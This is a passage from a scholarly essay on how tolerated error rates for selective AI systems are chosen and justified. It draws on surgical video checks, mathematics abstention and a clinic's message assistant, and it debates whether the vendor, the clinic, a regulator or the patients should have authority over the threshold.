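Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, studied an automated check for gallbladder surgery. Before the surgeon places the first clip, the system either confirms from the video that the anatomy is properly exposed or asks the surgeon to keep verifying. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, had language models solve mathematics problems with capped output length and withheld the answers that looked least certain. *ThinkJev* (2026) certifies when a component called System 1 may answer alone. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, made uncertain claims vaguer instead of deleting them, for example by giving only a person's birth year.

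The table adds four papers from earlier sections. All eight papers date from 2026 and came from two literature searches and a few leads, so they may not represent the field. A dash means that the method needs no δ or that the paper gives no value for δ where it introduces the limit.

| Paper | α | δ | What α limits | How the paper presents the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 10%, also 5% and 20% | 0.10 | False confirmations, as a share of the videos experts rejected | "a clinical choice"; 10% is lax, but stricter limits need more cases |
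| Chen and Li | 6.5% and 10% | – | Wrong answers, as a share of all problems | A target operators can change; the main text gives no reason for 6.5% |
| *ThinkJev* | 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% | 0.05 | Wrong answers, as a share of accepted answers | A set of targets |
| Liu and colleagues | 10%, later 5% to 20% | – | Wrong database queries, as a share of all questions | The level for a preregistered test |
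| Shen | 10% and 20% | 0.05 | Wrong answers, as a share of answers given | Something a deployment specifies |
| *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* | 10% | – | The average error rate | An opening example |
| Kotte | 5% to 40% | 0.10 | Average loss on the outputs released | 30% and 40% are realistic and useful for triage |
| Goren and colleagues | A range | – | False claims, as a share of all claims in the text | A target the user specifies |

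Most of these researchers did not offer their values as advice. Someone who tries 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% wants to know whether the method's guarantee holds at each. Liu and colleagues, for instance, recalculated their results at four limits to see whether lenient labels caused problems at all of them. For three of their four models, the error rate under a stricter automatic check was 2.1 to 2.6 times the 5% limit. At the 20% limit, where the system answered every question, it was still 1.3 to 1.4 times the limit. Any reasonable spread of values will do for this purpose, and demanding an ethical justification for each would be pointless.

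A value recommended for deployment needs a justification that considers the people it will affect. Kotte comes closest to recommending values, and Xiang and colleagues warn against relying on theirs. The others leave the choice open, which is reasonable for research on methods. The problem arises when someone copies an experiment's main value into a product.

The 6.5% limit in Chen and Li does not come from their own measure of success, although it looks too precise to be a convention. That measure is the share of problems answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly. With their larger model and the shorter cap, a 10% limit scored slightly higher than 6.5% on both sets of mathematics problems (28.2 against 26.8, and 11.3 against 10.8). The only reason to prefer 6.5% would be a belief that a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Many users would believe this, but the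 limit would then depend on a judgment that is not part of the score.

Sometimes the amount of data determines which limits are possible. Xiang and colleagues wanted a separate guarantee for disputed videos, in which one of three experts considered the anatomy properly exposed but the panel as a whole did not. With δ at 0.10, the test requires at least 22 such videos for a 10% limit, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%. Their training set had 135, so a 1% limit was not possible even if surgeons had wanted one.

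A 5% limit was possible, but the system then confirmed only 7% to 9% of the properly exposed cases in time, compared with 11% to 18% at a 10% limit. Khosravi and Huo's rule, to use the smallest limit at which an older method would answer anything, was also based on feasibility. That is a fair reason for choosing a limit in an experiment, but a hospital that finds 10% too lax should collect more cases or leave the check switched off.

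### Whose values a copied number carries

In *The scope of inductive risk*, Magnus (2021) starts from the argument from inductive risk and then describes people who never weigh the harm of being wrong. A student applies the 5% significance level as taught, without knowing that a different level would make one kind of error less likely and the other more likely. A physicist orders a Geiger counter from a catalogue and cannot judge the compromises its designers made. Someone relies on software whose maker keeps its workings secret and whose engineer rushed to meet a deadline.

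The results still involve a trade-off, even though it would be odd to say that they reflect these people's values. Magnus concludes that the trade-off can reflect the values of the wider community, an institution or people in the past. In the rushed engineer's software, it may reflect nobody's values. A clinic engineer who copies 10% from a tutorial resembles the student, except that statisticians understood the 5% rule as a standard for research. Whoever wrote the tutorial was not thinking about patients' messages, so this trade-off may also reflect nobody's values.

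Per Wikman-Svahn calls the persistence of past values in a practice "value inertia". According to Magnus, a lasting convention carries forward the trade-offs of the people who set it up, even after everyone has forgotten those trade-offs. Values or circumstances may have changed since, and people may be running risks they would reject if somebody spelled them out. Suppose the clinic chose 5% when it had two nurses. One of them leaves and the queue doubles, but the limit stays at 5% because that is the value in the configuration file.

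Magnus does not think people should review every trade-off. Weighing the costs of a belief requires further beliefs about those costs, and those beliefs have costs of their own, so the weighing would never end. An institution that constantly reopened all its practices would not function. Magnus holds that the trade-off has to be acceptable, but that the person making it need not always think it through. An institution still needs a way to revisit a practice when values or circumstances change.

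### Testing whether anyone examined a value

The charge that nobody examined a threshold is too vague to check until it says what examining would involve. Four tests make it more definite:

- Somebody compared the value with alternatives and looked at what each would lead to.
- Somebody recorded a reason for the choice.
- Somebody identified who bears the errors and who bears the deferrals.
- Somebody can change the value and is likely to notice when it needs changing.

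A value that fails all four is unexamined. Many values fail only some, and for those, naming the specific failures is more useful than repeating the charge that nobody examined them.

#### A default copied from a tutorial

A copied default fails the first three tests. It also fails the fourth because, although anyone can edit the line of code, nobody is watching for a reason to change it.

The first failure takes an afternoon to repair. With the clinic's calibration results and δ at 0.10, even the strictest threshold fails a selective limit of 3%, so the assistant answers nothing. At 5% it answers about 5,000 messages a month, and at 8% it could use a threshold of 0.70 and answer about 7,600. Once the medical director has seen these figures and kept 5%, the value passes the first test, even though it came from a tutorial. As with the menu of error rates, the comparison should use messages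 that are not part of the final calibration.

#### A threshold set after internal trials

Suppose the vendor's product team tries thresholds of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 in three friendly clinics for a month and picks 0.80 because it brings the fewest complaints. This value passes the first two tests if somebody wrote down the reason. The team can also change it in the next release.

The team did examine the value, but the third test shows that it counted the wrong people. As with age prediction, complaints come mainly from one side, here the patients who had to wait, so the team will set the threshold too low.

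#### A value derived from stated costs

Deriving the tolerated error rate from stated costs involves comparing alternatives, and those costs are a record of the reason for the choice. The rate is also easy to revise, since anyone who disputes a cost can change it and recalculate.

A derived limit can still fail the third test if the costs leave out patients' losses, as in the earlier calculation for the clinic's own budget. Value inertia affects derived limits too, because costs become outdated. If a clinic calculated its limit with an hourly wage and waiting time from five years ago, the limit reflects an old judgment, even though the formula makes it look current.

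#### Averages that hide the people affected

The surgical check shows why the third test needs data as well as good intentions. With the standard method and a 10% limit, the system wrongly confirmed 25 of the 238 rejected videos in the final test, or about 10.5%, but 8 of the 39 disputed ones, or 21%. Xiang and colleagues proved, under a simplified model of how experts vote, that a better recogniser makes this worse. A better recogniser learns what experts in general look for, so among rejected videos it gives the highest scores to those that some experts would have passed.

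Their alternative method applies the 10% limit to disputed videos as well. It wrongly confirmed 2 of the 39, but it confirmed only 10% of the properly exposed cases in time, down from 35%. Nobody could have judged this tradeoff from the average, and it may not be worth making, because a surgeon gains little from a check that fails to confirm nine out of ten good cases in time.

#### What passing the tests does not settle

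The police threshold for face matching passes most of the tests. Police chiefs compared two settings, recorded a reason and knew which groups had more false matches. The threshold can still be criticised for favouring the police over people who wrongly appear in searches, since examining a value does not guarantee that it is a good one.

The charge that nobody examined these values, as usually stated, is too strong when applied to AI laboratories. Anthropic gave a reason for limiting wrongful refusals and considered the biologists they affect, but outsiders cannot apply the first test without knowing which other settings Anthropic compared. They can fairly complain that they cannot check the company's examination, but that is different from claiming that it never happened.

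### In defence of conventional numbers

If every researcher justified a different error limit, nobody could compare their methods. Chen and Li compared their training method with three others on two sets of problems, using the same two limits for all four. Their method scored higher in all twelve comparisons, and differences in tolerated error cannot explain the result.

A shared number is much less useful when it limits different quantities. The 6.5% limit in Chen and Li applies to a joint rate, the share of all problems that receive a wrong answer. On the harder set, with the shorter cap, their larger model submitted right answers to 16.7% of problems and wrong answers to 5.8%, so about a quarter of its submitted answers were wrong. The 20% limit in Shen applies to a selective rate, the share of submitted answers that are wrong, and the best model's rate on school science questions was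 8.1%. In the surgical test, 7 of the 15 confirmations under the stricter method were wrong, although the system stayed within its 10% limit. The tasks differ too much to rank the systems by these figures, but a buyer who assumed that a 6.5% limit was stricter than a 20% limit would be badly misled.

Conventions also make it harder for a vendor to pick a limit that suits it. A vendor that has seen the clinic's calibration results might argue for a limit of 8% so that 0.70 passes. If everybody else uses 5%, the clinic will at least ask why this vendor doesn't. This is an advantage over a rule that accepts any justification, because people are good at finding reasons for what they want. However, a vendor held to 5% can still choose a lenient loss or lenient labels.

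Committing to a number in advance prevents the same abuse and lets people choose a number that suits the use. Before downloading the labels for the final test, Xiang and colleagues fixed their protocol, code, models and thresholds and computed a digital fingerprint of the 34 files, which would reveal any later change. They acknowledge that no third party recorded the date, so readers have to trust them about the order of events. A vendor could fix this by sending the fingerprint to the clinic.

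Conventional error rates suit research better than deployment. A paper can report results at 5% and 10% so that others can compare their own. An operator can keep a conventional rate if another value would not change the threshold. A deployed system's tolerated error rate affects too many people to be settled by habit, but a conventional value is a good starting point for comparing alternatives.

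### Recording the choice

An operator can show that somebody examined a value by keeping a one-page record. The clinic's might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limit | At most 5% of the replies sent are wrong, with δ = 0.10 |
| What counts as wrong | Any false statement; missing warnings do not count |
| Alternatives, tried on last year's messages | 3%: no replies sent. 5%: about 5,000 a month. 8%: about 7,600 a month |
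| Reason | The nurse can handle 5,000 messages a month, so a looser limit would add errors to shorten a queue that is already short |
| Who bears the errors | Patients, and relatives who act on a reply; the rate for second-language writers is unknown |
| Who bears the deferrals | Patients who wait, and the nurse |
| Decision | Medical director, 3 March, before clinicians labelled the messages for the final calibration |
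| Next review | In three months, or sooner if the average wait passes two days |

By design, the entries make the choice easy to challenge. A patient group could object, for example, that missing warnings should count. By listing the error rate for second-language writers as unknown, the clinic admits that it has only partly met the third test. The review date guards against value inertia.

Some of the information has to be recorded earlier in the process. Xiang and colleagues could measure errors on disputed videos only because their dataset kept each expert's vote, and they urge others to keep these votes too. If the vendor stores only a final label of "right" or "wrong" for each reply, nobody can later find out how often clinicians disagreed. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting the error rate under both a lenient and a strict check. For the clinic, that would mean reporting the rate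 with and without missing warnings counted as errors.

A record can also be dishonest. Somebody may choose the number for one reason, such as the price of a second nurse, and write down a more respectable one. Dating the entry before the results come in makes it harder to hide reasons that depend on the results, but not reasons that depend on the budget. The director's successor can still test the stated reason against events. If the stated reason was the nurse's capacity, and the limit stays the same after the clinic hires a second nurse, capacity was probably not the real reason.

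## Who is entitled to decide

According to the clinic's record, the medical director chose the 5% limit. A patient who reads the record might reasonably ask why the director was entitled to make that choice.

"Who chooses?" combines three questions: who is able to set the tolerated error rate, α, who is accountable for its results, and who has the right to set it. Ability is the easiest to establish, since anyone who can run the calibration can set α, even without authorization.

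Often one person sets the threshold and another, who may be a nurse, answers for the results. Most of the UK clinicians, administrators and developers in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* thought clinicians should bear ultimate responsibility for what happens to patients. One doctor, who signs the treatment orders, asked how much of the blame for bad AI advice falls on the developers. Most AI experts in *Bridging perspectives* also placed final responsibility on the health professional, though some thought it could shift back to developers who had not made clear when to use the system.

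Storer writes in *Who governs police AI?* that each UK police force largely decides for itself how to use AI. William Webster, the biometrics commissioner, advises on the surveillance camera code of practice, but the Home Secretary owns the code and Webster has no control over how forces use facial recognition. Thames Valley Police's software matched Alvi Choudhury to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, and officers arrested him at home in Southampton, 100 miles away. Choudhury, who says he has never been to Milton Keynes, had no power to prevent the error that led to his arrest.

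The vendor, the clinic, a regulator, the patients as a group and each patient can all claim the right to choose the tolerated error rate, on different grounds. Being able to set the rate or being liable for errors does not settle who has that right.

### The vendor and the clinic

The vendor's knowledge of how the system fails does not entitle it to choose the threshold. The vendor argues that it does, because a good threshold depends on how the system fails and the vendor knows this best. Both premises are often true, but knowing how often an error happens is different from knowing how much it matters. Schroeder points out in *The Limits of Democratizing Science* that scientists usually get little training in ethical, social or political values and have no clear claim to expertise on them. The same is true of the vendor's engineers.

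Patients can't choose a confidence score or a statistical test, so somebody with technical knowledge has to. This entitles the vendor to say which limits the system can meet. The vendor can also refuse to sell the assistant for uses it considers unsafe. But neither of these gives it the right to decide how many wrong replies patients should get.

The clinic has a better claim. It knows its patients and its nurse, and it may have to pay when something goes wrong. Wendy Parker and Greg Lusk have defended a similar idea for climate services, in which scientists prepare forecasts for a particular client. *Political Legitimacy in the Democratic View* (Lusk 2020) describes a manager planning the water supply from Lake Mead. If nothing shows which rainfall projection is most accurate, the scientists may choose the one with the most frequent drought, because the manager most wants to avoid running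 out of water.

The clinic is likewise the vendor's client, but its patients bear most of the harm. In the earlier example, the clinic bore only £80 of the £200 cost of a wrong reply. Even if a law made the clinic pay the full £200, that would not entitle it to cause the harm, just as being able to afford to replace a neighbour's window does not entitle someone to break it.

The clinic's director has authority over staffing and which services to offer, because patients chose to register there and no clinic can run without deciding how its staff spend their time. That authority is weaker if the next clinic is 40 miles away, since patients then had little choice about where to register.

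### The regulator

A regulator can claim a public mandate because the threshold imposes risks on many people who never agreed to them. In a democracy, such decisions belong to the public, and its elected representatives have given this one to the regulator. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk. The survey suggests that many experts don't trust companies to set their own limits, though it can't establish that a third party has the right to set them.

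The last premise is the weak one, because voters never considered whether 5% of replies may be wrong, and a legislature that asks for "acceptable" risk leaves an unelected official to choose the number.

In *Science as Public Service*, Hilligardt answers a parallel objection to scientists' value judgments by comparing scientists with civil servants, who can't avoid such judgments either. One US disability programme covered only people whose medical condition made them unable to work. This excluded people who could work but had no real chance of finding a job, so Congress told officials to be "realistic", which gave them more discretion. Hilligardt argues that such judgments can be legitimate without public approval of each one, provided that rules and principles constrain the institution and it performs its role in the democratic system well. Officials may sometimes even go against the public's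 expressed views. Hilligardt excludes commercial research from the argument, so the vendor can't rely on it.

The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli, whom Hilligardt quotes, thinks this is not enough. In her view, laws and policies lose their democratic legitimacy unless people can take part in administrative decisions and contest them. Hilligardt does not object to participation but denies that every judgment must follow the public's view.

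Hicks (2023) describes a case that supports Cordelli's demand for a way to object. Under the first Trump administration, the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to restrict the studies it could use, in effect requiring open data. The stated reason was to make the science more reliable and reduce false positives. The proposal drew about a million comments, most sharply negative, and many critics said it would delay protections for health and the environment. A regulator that set a very strict δ for the clinic could provoke the same dispute, since patients would wait longer for better evidence.

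People may not accept a tolerated error rate just because independent experts chose it. Horizons' *Science, democracy, and the terms of engagement* (2026) describes research in which people in European democracies valued experts' independence but disapproved of their role in policy when it conflicted with their own interests and values.

### The people affected

Patients can argue that the threshold imposes risks on them, and that people should have a say in the risks others impose on them. This principle is hard to reject, but the threshold also affects the nurse, relatives who act on a reply, and people who pay for emergency care. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count everyone affected as a stakeholder, often including the public at large, and want collective input on the labels, the loss and the target accuracy. They accept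 that some groups should count for more at some stages, and suggest that a deliberative council advised by experts could set these weights, though somebody would then have to choose the council. An imperfect council still seems better than leaving patients out, but some patients may disagree with it.

#### Democratic endorsement

Philosophers who accept the argument from inductive risk have asked whose values scientists should use. Kristen Intemann, whose view Lusk discusses, argues that value judgments in climate modelling are legitimate if they promote democratically endorsed aims. The people affected therefore have to help set the aims, for example through advisory boards like those in HIV research. Scientists can then judge how best to serve those aims. At the clinic, patients might decide that catching emergencies comes first and shorter waits second, and leave the settings to the engineer.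 However, these two aims are compatible with a wide range of error limits. Korf's *Respecting Public Investment in Science Through Criteria for Legitimate Non-Epistemic Value Influence* examines four interpretations of democratic endorsement and finds problems with all of them.

Schroeder argues in *Democratic Values* that scientists should base their main results on the values of the public or its representatives, found through deliberation, a referendum or surveys. They should first filter out illegitimate values, such as racist ones, and "launder" values that are crude or depend on false beliefs. For example, a patient who wants no AI errors because they believe that nurses never make any would first need to learn the nurse's error rate. Scientists may add a separate analysis based on other values.

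Schroeder doubts that openness about values is enough without a fair process that includes the people affected. A major 1996 study of global disease attributed 10.5% of the burden to psychiatric conditions. Without two of its value choices, which gave less weight to future harm and more weight to harm in the middle years of life, the figure was 5.6%. Schroeder counts more than ten value choices that affected the study, too many for an ordinary reader to trace. The clinic's one-page record is much easier to follow, but patients learn from it only what the director values. If they had taken part in a fair process, those who lost would at least have had their views counted.

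Some people would be outvoted every time, though. Schroeder suggests that democratic principles may require giving extra weight to groups that have suffered exclusion. In *The Limits of Democratizing Science*, Schroeder also argues that scientists should reject a public judgment that denies people's equality, such as a proposal to believe White patients' reports of pain but question those of Black patients. The majority's authority comes from the equality of citizens, so it doesn't extend to denying that equality. Scientists may not reject a judgment merely because they think it is wrong, even gravely wrong. Otherwise different scientists would overrule the public on different issues, and their own values would shape the results again.

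If a patient panel voted that wrong replies to second-language writers should count half as much as other errors, the director would have to refuse. The right response is less clear if the panel chooses one average limit because separate limits would lengthen the queue. In the earlier example, the average rate was 5%, but the rate for a tenth of patients was 14%. The panel may have meant no disrespect, but the result is still very unequal. This is a good reason to settle limits for groups outside an ordinary majority vote.

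#### Public deliberation

Lusk objects that supporters of democratic endorsement rarely explain what makes a procedure democratic. People who volunteer for such procedures often have a special interest in the topic, so using their values may only replace one unrepresentative group with another.

Lusk's own standard comes from deliberative democracy. Anyone with an interest in the decision should be able to take part, with equal standing and without coercion. Participants should take each other's reasons seriously and offer reasons that others could recognise. They can vote if they still disagree. A real meeting is more legitimate the closer it comes to these ideals. A questionnaire about error rates falls well short of them because respondents don't have to listen to each other.

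The stage of the discussion also matters. While people are still deciding what to do about Lake Mead, one group may present an analysis based on the worst rainfall projection and another may use an average, provided both disclose which they used. Once a representative body has decided that research should focus on the worst case, the scientists have to follow that decision whatever their client prefers. Similarly, the vendor may bring figures for an 8% limit to the clinic's meeting, but it can't run the assistant at 8% after the participants have settled on 5%.

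A small clinic can't easily organise all this. Schroeder thinks scientific societies should usually find out the public's values for their whole field, because the societies have more resources and researchers benefit from common standards. A medical college could do this once for all message assistants. Each clinic would then only have to ask about local matters, such as how long people are willing to wait.

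### A risk that falls on one patient

Suppose a patient who hates waiting asks the clinic to lower the threshold for their own messages from 0.85 to 0.70. If the patient writes once a month and the calibration results apply to them, the assistant will answer about nine of their messages a year instead of six, but they can expect a wrong reply about every 20 months instead of every five years. The nurse gets three fewer messages a year, so nobody else waits longer.

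The patient argues that adults may take risks that fall only on themselves, and that this is such a risk. Schroeder describes the opposite case, in which a study based on democratic values declares a pesticide safe, but Sally worries far more about health risks than most people do. She should accept that the government may permit the pesticide, but she can reasonably refuse to use it in her own garden. If Sally may be stricter than the public in her own garden, it is hard to see why the patient may not be less strict about their own messages.

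One objection is that the patient may not be choosing freely. If the clinic has cut the nurse's hours so much that replies take a week, a patient's decision to accept an unreliable answer tonight reveals little about how much error they would tolerate if the wait were shorter. The clinic can't treat such choices as consent to a looser error limit for everybody, and it should shorten the wait before relying on them at all.

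The second premise also does not always hold. A parent asking about a child's dose is taking a risk on the child's behalf, and a wrong answer about an infectious rash can harm other people. The clinic can exclude such messages from personal settings.

At 0.70, 6.4% of the assistant's replies in calibration were wrong, which is above the clinic's 5% limit. If a fifth of patients chose 0.70 and sent the same kinds of messages as everyone else, the overall error rate would be about 4.1%, so the clinic could let this group exceed 5% and still meet the limit on average. But patients who choose quick replies may send different messages, perhaps more urgent ones, so the clinic would have to check their error rate separately.

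With these precautions, the patient has a stronger claim to decide than the clinic. A regulator might still want to cap the error rate patients can choose, because a vendor could make the loosest setting the easiest to select.

### A shared queue

Now suppose a cautious patient wants the nurse to answer everything. The risk of a wrong reply from the assistant is still the patient's own, but the nurse's time is not. In an invented month of 160 working hours, the nurse can handle 5,100 messages. If messages arrive at random and take varying times to answer, a standard queueing formula gives

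average time to a reply, in working hours = 160 / (5,100 − messages received)

With 5,000 messages a month, the average wait is 1.6 hours. If the patient writes once a month and the assistant would have answered half of their messages, their choice adds half a message a month to the queue. Everyone else who writes to the nurse then waits about 29 seconds longer per message, which adds up to 40 hours a month across all their messages. If 1% of patients make this choice, the nurse gets 50 more messages a month and the average wait doubles to 3.2 hours. At 2%, the nurse can't keep up and the queue grows without limit.

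If the nurse had more spare time and could handle 6,000 messages, the same 1% would raise the average only from 9.6 minutes to 10.1. So the clinic's staffing decision determines how much one patient's caution harms the others.

The cautious patient might reply that they are asking only for a nurse, which everybody had before the clinic bought the assistant. If the clinic bought the assistant to replace a second nurse, that is a fair complaint against the clinic, but it doesn't give the patient a greater claim on the remaining nurse than other patients have.

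*Ethics of AI in Medicine* discusses a harsher version of this problem, deciding who gets ventilators and other scarce treatments, which requires weighing values such as the chance of survival, quality of life and past injustice. The article argues that AI gives people an opportunity to make these values explicit instead of leaving them to medical professionals alone. By the same reasoning, everyone who shares the nurse should have a say in who may use more of the nurse's time.

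The clinic could let anybody choose the nurse but put those messages behind the ones the assistant couldn't answer. Other patients' average wait for an answer would then stay at about 1.6 hours, and only those who chose the nurse would wait longer. But with 50 such messages a month and the original staffing, they would wait about 160 working hours on average, or a whole month, which hardly leaves them a choice. The clinic and its patients would have to agree to reserve some of the nurse's time, give priority to frail patients, or pay for more staff.

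### Dividing the authority

No candidate has a good claim to the whole decision, so it makes sense to divide it. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure rate before anyone tests the system. Their symbol for this rate is δ, which corresponds to α here. In their view, the choice can't be "delegated to the developer". The number and the reasons for it would go on record, where the people affected could contest them. They don't specify how the authority should choose the number, only that it must be able to defend the process to those people.

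In their example of automatic emergency braking, the authority divides a total failure rate among conditions such as glare and a scratched lens, weighting each by how often it occurs. The clinic could do the same with types of message. If a tenth of the assistant's replies concern doses, a limit of 1% on those and 5.4% on the rest keeps the total error rate just under 5%. A regulator could fix the total and let the clinic propose the split.

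Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion. Confirming that rate at 99% confidence with the inequality they propose would take more than two billion billion samples. Their test also measures whether small disturbances change a correct output, so it would not show how often the clinic's replies are wrong. The clinic would do better to combine Levy and Perl's division of authority with labelled replies and learn-then-test.

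Here is one way to divide the choices:

| Choice | Who makes it | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Regulator lists the errors that must count; clinic and patient panel may add others | Patients, nurses and the vendor |
| Outer limit on α | Regulator, after public deliberation | Clinics and patient groups |
| α in use | Medical director, with the panel, at or below the outer limit | Any patient, and the nurse |
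| δ | Regulator | Clinics and patient groups |
| Group limits | Regulator | Members of the groups |
| Personal settings | Each patient, as far as the queue allows | The clinic, if others bear the risk |

The vendor's engineer then computes the threshold and reports which limits the assistant can meet.

The clinic shouldn't choose δ, because a clinic that wants more automatic replies gains from a weaker standard of evidence. A regulator can also see the effect across many clinics. With δ at 0.10, up to 100 of 1,000 clinics could be expected to exceed their limit, which no single clinic would notice. But the regulator has to consider how much work a stricter δ adds for nurses. In the clinic's results, lowering δ from 0.10 to 0.01 sent the nurse another 1,000 messages a month.

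#### Where the division could fail

The vendor could undermine the regulator's limit by changing which errors are included in the loss. At a threshold of 0.70, counting missing warnings as errors raises the clinic's error rate from 6.4% to 10.4% of replies sent. If the regulator sets only an outer limit of 8%, whoever writes the labelling guide decides whether the clinic complies.

Clinics may also treat the outer limit as a recommendation. A director who has chosen 5% will face pressure to move to 8% whenever the nurse is ill, and can truthfully say that the regulator allows it. The director should therefore have to give the panel a reason for any increase and a date when the old limit returns.

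A right to contest the tolerated error rate is of little use without information. Silk (2021), in *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?*, observes that many companies hide their models' results, so people harmed by an error have to prove the system wrong against evidence of its success. Routine records can help. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, on AI in women's reproductive health, recommends recording and analysing each time a clinician overrides the system, because repeated overrides may reveal patients' preferences or errors in the model. The clinic could count how often a nurse has to correct a reply the assistant has already sent, and publish the figure monthly.

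The panel also needs some power. Wikipedia's editors can see Automoderator's setting and propose another, but Webster can only advise on a code somebody else owns. The clinic's director could be required to accept the panel's objection or answer it in writing within a month, and the panel could then take the dispute to the regulator.

The most likely failure is that nobody is held responsible for a bad result. After a patient takes a wrong dose, the vendor can blame the clinic's α, the clinic can point out that its α was within the regulator's limit, and the regulator can blame the vendor's labels. Each should be responsible for its own choice, so a vendor that marked dangerous omissions as correct should be responsible for those labels even if the clinic set α too high. The nurse should be responsible for the replies they wrote, and for the threshold only if they helped set it.
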